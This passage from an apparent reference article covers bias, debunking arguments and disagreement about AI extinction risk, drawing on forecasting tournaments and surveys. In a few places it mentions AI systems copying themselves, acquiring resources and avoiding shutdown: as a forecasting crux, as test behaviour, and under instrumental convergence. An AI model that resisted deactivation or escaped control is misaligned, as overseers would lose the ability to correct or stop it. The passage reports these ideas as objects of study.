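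However, the argument only moves the problem to the priors. The supporter's ratings are reasonable given her prior of 80%, but she may have got that figure from her family. If so, an irrelevant influence has affected her judgment of both studies, even though she reasoned perfectly from her prior. Reading more studies will not help if they keep balancing out, because she will be back at 80% after each pair. Her view and the opponent's will converge only if the evidence favours one side. Three more favourable studies than unfavourable ones would take the opponent from 20% to 87%.

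The ratings are also poor support for the prior belief that produced them. Suppose someone says that the supporter believes in deterrence because of her family, and she answers that she has read the research and found the opposing study weak. She found it weak partly because she already believed in deterrence, so if she counts its weakness as a further reason for her view, she is using her prior belief twice. A critic who hears her verdict learns something about the study, but also a good deal about what she believed before reading it.

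Besides having different priors, people may disagree about how likely a piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. Guess and Coppock note that even backlash can then be consistent with Bayes' theorem. Such a disagreement is about epistemic standards, as in the version of Cohen's story where each university teaches its own standards.

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin and his colleagues report three studies that adjusted for people's prior beliefs about the facts. Political identity still affected how people reasoned. People who scored higher on tests of thinking did not show a larger effect of identity, but their prior beliefs tended to affect their reasoning more. This makes it harder to treat a thoughtful person's conclusion as independent of what she already believed.

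### Arguments that do not follow

Priors are a much weaker excuse when the question is only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A proof checker gives the same answer whatever anyone believes, but people often do not. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short arguments such as this one:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
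- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The conclusion follows, though people find it hard to believe. One might instead conclude from the same premises that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This second conclusion is obviously true, but it does not follow, since the premises would still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

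The experimenters told the students to assume the information was true and say only whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who said it did.

| Type of conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Follows, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Does not follow, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
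| Does not follow, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

The second and third experiments ruled out several quirks of wording, and the third also gave stronger instructions about logic. Neither change removed the effect. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with political content.

If half the arguments are valid, then on the figures from the third experiment, a student's acceptance of an argument with a believable conclusion raises the probability that it is valid only from 50% to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.67), or 58%. Acceptance of an argument with an unbelievable conclusion raises it to 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.06), or 90%. These figures suggest that a person's acceptance of an argument is much better evidence that it is valid when it goes against her own inclination than when she already believed the conclusion.

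Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said about their reasoning. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Attention to the premises seems to have helped students judge the argument correctly, unless they were justifying answers they had reached in some other way. But it did little to stop them from accepting an invalid argument for a believable conclusion. Of the 17 students who mentioned both premises of such an argument, 13 accepted it and could truthfully have said that they had considered the premises.

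Psychologists disagree about how people's beliefs bias their judgments of arguments. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only of those they disagree with. They also consider that people may check both but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to be *necessary*. Chad Dube and colleagues argued in 2010 that believing a conclusion mostly makes people readier to answer "valid" and does not affect how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. A later reanalysis of 22 studies largely supports this view. If it is right, people notice the same signs of a bad argument whether or not they like its conclusion, but they need more of those signs to reject it when they do.

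### Looking inward for bias

A person who accepts all this may still not notice when it happens to her. During research on thin air, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators shut themselves in a steel chamber and pumped out much of the air. Two of them meant to stay for an hour, but onlookers saw that they were blue and shaking and let air back in. One had written an indignant, barely legible note that "some bastard has turned tap". Ballantyne uses the story to illustrate the pilot's predicament.

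People have trouble noticing their own biases. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which people read descriptions of various biases and rated how prone they were to each. Stanford students rated themselves less prone than the average American, members of a seminar rated themselves less prone than their classmates, and travellers at an airport rated themselves less prone than other travellers there. The Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, but the members of a seminar cannot on average be less biased than the seminar as a whole.

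Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. Most rated themselves better than average. The researchers told them that people tend to do this and asked whether it had affected their own answers. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, about a quarter agreed that it had, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

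Ballantyne describes three causes that psychologists have found for this blind spot. People like to think well of themselves. They assume they see the world as it is, so they suspect bias in anyone who disagrees. And they judge others by their behavior but themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke write that even very bad human judgments "do not smell". Someone who looks inward may find only her effort to be fair, and take this as evidence that she was. In experiments by Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people still saw more bias in others than in themselves after reading and hearing what the others had been thinking.

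Katherine Hansen, Emily Pronin and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (2014). In two of their three experiments, people rated paintings, some after looking at the artist's name. The participants considered this a biased way to judge, although a famous name may be some evidence of quality. The names affected their ratings, but they still claimed afterwards to have been fairly objective. In the last experiment, people predicted beforehand how biased the method would make them, and after using it they rated themselves as more objective than they had predicted.

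Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave 482 undergraduates standard problems on which people tend to make mistakes, such as ignoring how common something is. To measure the blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, they also asked the students how likely they and other students were to make each mistake. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012) reports that students with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. These students may have been partly right about themselves, because able people do avoid many biases. But students who did not think themselves less biased than others were no better at avoiding the mistakes, so admitting to bias in general does not seem to help much.

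There is some doubt about what surveys of the bias blind spot measure. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports two experiments, with 1,057 participants in all, that found the effect again. The results best supported the idea that it comes largely from how people interpret the researchers' questions. A question that describes a common human failing may prompt people to say that others have it, without revealing much about how they see themselves. This criticism applies more to the surveys than to the ratings of paintings, which actually changed.

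### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside universities to judge pairs of moral cases, such as the trolley cases about pushing a person and pulling a switch. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, even though philosophers are trained to examine arguments and often know the standard examples.

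The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This is more serious than a shift in judgments about trolley cases, because a philosopher who seeks reflective equilibrium may correct her other judgments using a principle she accepted partly because of the order of the cases.

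In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the bias in their judgments. The bias was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the question, or who claimed expertise in it.

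In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases, but did a little better than laypeople in some cases.

These experiments concern quick verdicts on short cases, so they don't show that philosophical training is useless for examining an argument over months, as Cohen did with Quine's. Many philosophers would also have given the same verdict in either order, but an individual cannot easily tell whether she is one of them. She sees the cases in only one order, and the influence appears only when someone compares the groups, as with the hidden cues in Vavova's example of the puppy.

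### Trying to correct a bias one cannot see

People who cannot detect a bias may still be able to reduce it. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death penalty in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as they could, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The request to be unbiased did little, but considering the opposite largely removed the difference in how people treated the two studies. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

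This makes sense if the participants were already trying to be fair. Telling them to try harder gave them nothing new to do, but the question about the opposite result gave them a specific comparison to make. It can also help someone whose prior is reasonable. The death penalty supporter in the earlier calculation *should* trust a study less if it disagrees with her. But if she judges its methods before she learns the result, she can separate her assessment of the methods from her prior and avoid counting the prior twice.

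Ballantyne quotes a warning by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that people who try hard to consider the opposite often convince themselves that they were right all along. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to find ten struggled, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives, and became more confident that the actual outcome had been likely. Someone whose teachers never showed her a good case for the other side may also struggle to think of arguments for it, even if strong ones exist.

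Considering the opposite also works best when the person's own standards condemn the bias. A supporter who finds that she would have accepted the same method in a study that favored her side can see her inconsistency. But if her teachers taught her to distrust statistical studies in general, she will distrust the study whatever its result. She will find her judgments consistent and be reassured, just as repeated checks reassured Ruth when her standards were at fault.

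Practice with feedback seems more promising than simply learning about biases. Smith and Peloghitis, in *Approaching Cognitive Bias in Critical Thinking Instruction*, cite an argument by Ariella Kristal and Laurie Santos (2021) that explicit knowledge of a bias is not enough to counter it. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single training session meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Some happened to have the session before working on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and others after it. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmation bias would favour. This is encouraging because nobody had told them that the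 case had anything to do with bias. However, the researchers could call one answer to the case inferior, which they could not do in a dispute about analyticity.

Ballantyne is pessimistic about what people can do alone. He follows Wilson and Brekke, who think that to correct a bias, people must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and strength, and have enough control over their thinking to adjust for it. He suggests that people could sometimes let someone else decide, as journal editors and department chairs do when they have a personal interest in a decision. It is harder to hand over the question of whether God exists than a decision about a paper, and the person would still have to choose whom to ask.

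Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review evidence that people sometimes approve of biased or motivated thinking. Someone may believe, for example, that she owes a friend the benefit of the doubt. If she knows she is giving it and thinks this is right, a better technique for detecting bias will not change her mind.

### Hearing where a belief came from

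The people in most of these experiments did not know what had influenced them. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo (2020), in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, asked how people respond when they learn where a belief came from. In their first experiment, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a certain brain region was active when he stated one of his beliefs. They rated how much more or less confident he should become on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.36 if the region was usually associated with true beliefs and −0.40 if it was usually associated with false ones. So people treated an unreliable source as a reason for doubt, but not when the belief was moral.

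Some participants learned only that the region was active when people had beliefs on that subject. This was no evidence of whether Michael was right, but they thought he should become *more* confident, by 0.83 on average. Plunkett and colleagues suspected that people assumed the activity was normal and took that as a sign that the belief was true. In a second experiment, with 107 people, the average change was 0.75 when the region was working normally and about zero when it was not.

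A later experiment, with 196 people, separated "normal" in the sense of common from "normal" in the sense of working properly. Participants read about Michael, who believes in God and learns that his belief goes with a pattern of brain activity. Whether the pattern was common or rare made no difference to how confident they thought he should be. But they thought he should become more confident if it came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" (an average of 0.39), and less confident if it came from a defect (−0.45). Nearly half of those who began the experiment failed questions about what they had read, but including them did not change the result.

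Unlike Street, these participants tended to count proper evolved function in a belief's favour. They need a further reason for this, as Koon's story of the aliens shows. Their answers may also help explain why many people are not troubled to hear that their upbringing shaped their views, since a child who picks up her parents' opinions is developing normally. Plunkett and colleagues did not test this with schools or families in general, but they found the same pattern when the explanation was a normal or disturbed attachment to one's parents.

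People also apply these explanations unevenly. In an experiment with 258 people, participants said their own belief would become stronger if normal functioning explained it, or if abnormal functioning explained the opposite belief. In the last experiment, 539 people judged a supposed discovery about the brains of believers or atheists. They said, among other things, whether they would accept it, whether schools should teach it and whether other researchers should repeat it first. Atheists were more sceptical when the discovery traced atheism to small seizures or another abnormality than when it traced it to normal activity. When the discovery was about belief in God, they were more sceptical of the normal explanation. Believers showed no clear difference between the two explanations, though they were more sceptical than atheists of all the discoveries. An atheist who asked for a replication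 could have defended the request as ordinary scientific caution, but she would have found it hard to tell from her answer alone whether she would have been as cautious about the other side.

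## 2022 to 2026: The merits reply from believers and doubters about AI risk

Believers in AI risk think there is a serious chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity this century, and doubters think the chance is very small. Each side accuses the other of absorbing its view from its surroundings, and people on both sides reply that they have examined the arguments.

### What each side says about the other

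The best-known charge against believers comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost any mental task, go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, whose supporters want technology to take people beyond their biological limits; rationalism, an online community devoted to reasoning well; and effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

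The charge applies to AI's enthusiasts as well as those who fear it, and Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both groups to the same movements. Gebru and Torres do not say that AGI would be harmless. They urge researchers to work instead on well-defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols. Their argument counts against the belief that AI may kill everyone only if people in these circles would believe it whether or not the danger was real. That is plausible for someone who joined for companionship and picked up the worry later, but less plausible for someone who joined because they were already worried.

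Some people attribute doubters' calm about AI risk to money, professional training or a habit of dismissing catastrophe. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a prominent believer who posts as So8res, asks whether it changes the morality of building a dangerous technology "if you get paid billions of dollars along the way". He is writing about leaders of AI companies who admit that the danger is sizable, not about doubters, but the same money could also make doubt more comfortable.

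*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which eleven believers and eleven doubters argued for eight weeks. The researchers name professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible reasons for the disagreement, and say that the doubters tended to start from the idea that the world changes slowly. A doubter they call Blake said that believers spend too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". Blake also summed up the complaint that doubters cling to base rates (how often similar things have happened before).

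Elga, Christensen and Vavova developed their tests for other subjects, and applying them to these charges is this reference's own step.

### College, LessWrong and the arguments themselves

Another doubter in the study, Gus, had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. But he had "spent enough time at college discussing such thought experiments" to be very sceptical of them, and he doubted that the two sides would ever settle the matter.

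So Gus did examine the arguments, using a standard he learned at college, much as Cohen examined Quine's arguments with standards he learned at Oxford. It may be a good standard, since anyone who has watched many clever arguments fail has some reason to distrust the next one. But the thought experiments students discuss at college seldom have answers anyone can look up, so students mostly find out whether their teachers and friends were convinced.

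Wesley, one of the believers, thought the basic case was not hard to understand. People are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Wesley told Blake on a call that comparisons with past events were less useful here than usual, and that it was better to argue from the facts about AI itself. This is almost purely the merits reply. It gives Wesley's grounds, and White would say that Wesley may reason from them. But the case would seem just as easy to follow to a believer whose friends had trained her to find it intuitive.

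Peter McCluskey, who took part in an earlier tournament on the same questions, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype. He therefore arrived unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. His circle had affected which objections he met, and perhaps also how strong they seemed. It may also have helped him, because people on that forum followed AI closely. In Vavova's terms, the same circle can be an irrelevant influence on one of his opinions and a source of evidence for another.

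### Parts of the case that people can observe

Blake quoted a researcher who wrote that people can check most theories by observation or mathematics, but that for AI risk "neither of these are available". This is true of the conclusion, since nobody can yet observe the year 2100, but people can check some of the claims that lead to it.

The case for AI risk depends partly on what AI systems can do, how they behave when people test them, and how both will change in the next few years. If a believer's friends have given her an exaggerated idea of what AI can do, she can correct it by trying the systems. A doubter whose colleagues laugh at AI can do the same. On such matters neither has to defend how she came to her opinion, because a test gives both of them the same result.

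To get from these observations to a probability of catastrophe, one also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, what to compare AI with, and how far to trust a long argument about something that has never happened. These decisions depend on epistemic standards. The observations and the standards are not completely separate. If a model tries to avoid being switched off in a test, people can agree on what it did but may still disagree about what that implies for much more capable systems in fifty years.

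If believers and doubters disagreed mostly about things people can observe, or if one side hadn't heard the other's arguments, then spending enough time together should bring their views closer.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a large scale from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's views much.

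The organisers had sorted people by background, not opinion, so the result somewhat resembles the split between Oxford and Harvard in that a person's training predicted her answer. But the experts knew more about AI and the superforecasters knew more about forecasting, so either group might have been more reliable because of its training.

Some readers had simpler explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. Others suspected the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute designed the joint study partly to test these explanations, and published it in March 2024.

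Nine of the eleven doubters were superforecasters, and all had taken part in the tournament. The believers were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the wider effective altruist community had recommended them, so they came largely from the circles that Torres describes. The doubters read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most questioned outside experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the median believer 31.

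By "existential catastrophe" the researchers meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Believers | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
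| Someone develops AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Each side's median on the main question moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value, but the believers still thought catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the doubters did. Not all of these small changes were due to the arguments. Six believers lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 was released. One credited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the doubters, five raised their estimates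 and four lowered them.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments does not explain much of the disagreement that remained. Both sides could truthfully say that they had considered the case on its merits, so having done so does not help show who judged it better, as Cohen noticed about himself and Harman. The study was small, though, and the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence of how persuadable people are in general.

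The independence requirement says a participant should judge each side's reliability without relying on her own view of the arguments. The doubters could point to their forecasting records, but most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions resolved within two years. The believers could point to their knowledge of AI, but that differs from knowing how to forecast a century ahead. So neither side had a strong independent reason to think itself much more reliable than the other, and someone who accepts the requirement should probably have moved further toward the other side than most participants did.

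It is hard to say how far. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Their geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal steps, is about 1.5%. Someone who gives both sides equal weight still needs a reason to choose between these methods, and the choice changes the answer more than sixfold.

### What the cruxes could and could not settle

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median believer gave this a 25% chance and the median doubter 1%. Learning the answer is expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical believer and a typical doubter.

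One pair of participants illustrates why the figure is so low. Riley, a believer, put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and Flint, a doubter, put it at 1.1%.

| | Riley | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 55% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 35% | 1.3% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do not | 23.9% | 1.1% |

The gap between Flint and Riley will grow from 28.9 points to 33.7 if the testers find these abilities and shrink to 22.8 if they don't. The result will either greatly surprise Flint or moderately surprise Riley, so it can correct their views of what AI will be able to do by 2030. But it will barely affect their larger disagreement about how much danger such abilities would bring.

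Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether a piece of evidence would raise or lower the risk. The researchers asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming. Believers disagreed with one another about this, and so did doubters, whereas the engineers agreed on how to interpret dry years.

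### Three standards on which the sides differ

The two groups gave almost the same chance that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people at everything else, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of these disagreements stemmed from more general disagreements.

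| | Believers tended to think | Doubters tended to think |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | It would be extraordinary for people to survive alongside smarter machines | It would be extraordinary for AI to end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years |
| What to compare AI with | The arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out | Earlier technologies, which spread slowly, and false alarms about them |
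| Long theoretical arguments | They are useful where nothing similar has happened before | They usually fail when they meet the real world |

Both groups accepted the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. They may partly have been answering different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side that you have seen and up to three more stars on sides that you haven't. You could reasonably say 1/6 if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, counting only the star you know about, but you might say 4/6 if she asks whether a star *could* come up. Similarly, someone who asks whether anyone has shown that AI is dangerous may arrive at a low figure, while someone who asks whether anyone has ruled out the danger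 may arrive at a high one from the same evidence. They could discover this by answering both questions, but they would still have to decide which answer matters more when choosing what to do.

The choice of comparison is harder to settle. Wesley made a point about it that a doubter can accept without giving up her standards, which is that if different comparisons suggest different priors, nobody should start out extremely confident. Suppose a doubter thinks that the comparison with earlier technologies implies a risk of 0.1%, and that the comparison with the arrival of humans implies 20%. If she gives the second comparison even a tenth of the weight, her estimate becomes

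(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.09%.

To stay at 0.12%, she would have to give it only about a thousandth of the weight. A believer who weights the two comparisons equally drops from 20% to about 10%, a much smaller proportional change.

This calculation seems to favour believers, but it would make almost any alarming comparison seem important. If people gave 1% of the weight to a prophet who says the world will certainly end next year, their estimate of the risk would rise to at least 1%. So a doubter may insist on a reason to give a comparison any weight. She might say that early humans competed with other animals for food and land, while people design AI and choose where to use it. That reply is reasonable, but she has to judge its strength by her sense of which differences matter, which her training may also have shaped.

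How much a person trusts a long argument depends partly on what they think needs explaining. Teshi, a believer, observed that doubters list the things that must go wrong for humans to die out, while believers list what must go right for humans to survive. The two lists can give very different risks even when no single step's probability looks absurd. Suppose five things must go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If instead five things must go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%.

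It is therefore useful to do the calculation both ways, as a version of considering the opposite. Someone who gets a risk of 0.24% one way and 67% the other will know that at least one of her lists is wrong. Like the woman who held three inconsistent beliefs about foreigners, she can't tell which from logic alone. But comparing the results can reveal a fault that she would miss by going over the same list again, just as Ruth missed the fault in her standards despite repeated checks.

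Believers and doubters gave different weight to a possible theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The median estimate in both groups was a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a solution that most experts thought should work. This would lower the median believer's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2% but leave the median doubter's unchanged. The believers were to choose the experts, so the doubters may have distrusted the experts as well as the theory.

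### Whose change of mind would matter

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For doubters, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. For believers, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, though the median doubter would learn nothing from that.

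These participants were asking about a change of mind among their peers, which can be informative even if the peers share their bias. Agreement would be weaker evidence. If Ruth and Tom have the same teacher, for example, Tom's agreement should not reassure her. But if superforecasters' training makes them slow to accept stories of catastrophe, it would be striking if they accepted this one, just as accepting an argument is better evidence that it is valid when its conclusion is unwelcome. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise think participants would take such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, rather than simply follow their friends.

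The arrangement works badly if everyone in a group waits for the others to move. It also gives outsiders little influence. A doubter who says that only a superforecaster could surprise her has already decided whose judgment is good, and she may well have learned that from her circle.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

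| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In 2022 the median expert expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. If someone began with equal trust in each group's view of how fast AI was advancing, the olympiad result alone should raise her trust in the experts' view to 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3), or about 79%. She can make this correction without having an opinion about extinction.

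Over all 38 questions, experts on the relevant subject and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts, who were also more worried, are better judges. The institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their views on long-range risks. So neither believers nor doubters can defend their estimates of the risk by pointing to the short-range record of people who share them.

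This finding is limited because most of the questions were not about AI, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI. There was also no correlation in three years of results, but one could appear later. Even so, believers and doubters both need some other reason to think they are the better judges of the risk.

The results also complicate the charge that doubters habitually expect too little change. In climate technology, both groups expected too much. The median superforecaster predicted that equipment would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but it captured 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. Assuming that the world usually changes slowly has therefore worked well on many subjects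 but badly on AI benchmarks. The record can't show which of these an AI catastrophe resembles, and so whether the assumption would work there.

Forecasters have sometimes been right about AI too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 points.

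### Moving closer on capabilities

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of how important AI will be. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

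On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. The median superforecaster thought that by 2028 AI would succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, while the median expert said 2030. Both gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The expert sample differs from the one in 2022, so the comparison between the years is rough. But the newer forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters' training prevents them from learning about AI.

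Believers have also revised their timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. Like Ruth's rejection of an argument for her favoured conclusion, these revisions are evidence that the forecasters' circle had not simply fixed their dates for them, although they give no information about the forecasters' views on whether AGI would be dangerous.

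The superforecasters' revisions do not seem to have made them pessimistic. Nearly 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. So a person can accept much of what believers say about the pace of AI without sharing their fears.

The AGI question also depends on a standard, because it asks whether most panel members will *agree* that AGI exists. A forecaster therefore has to predict her colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. The institute's detailed definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much. Even so, two people could expect the same machines in 2047 and disagree about whether the panel would count them as AGI. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing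 LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after readers pointed out a mistake in how it had reported such a question.

### Inside and outside an AI company

If a disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do, events can settle much of it. The disagreement between people who work at an AI company and everyone else may be of this kind. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

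A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public seem to differ in their experiences of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market.

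Anthropic staff may well expect so much because they work there, but that doesn't tell an outsider whether to trust them. Using AI all day gives them evidence about what it can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters. Staff also have colleagues who expect rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in that progress. The survey can't separate these influences. But by 2030 people will be able to see whether AI does most of the staff's work, and anyone whose job misled them will then have a chance to find out.

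The survey did not cover whether AI will kill anyone, so it does not show that believers and doubters also differ only in their experience. In the joint study, the two groups gave similar chances of very capable AI by 2100 but drew very different conclusions from it.

### A proof that nobody had expected so soon

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers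 are distributed and the best known of the seven problems.

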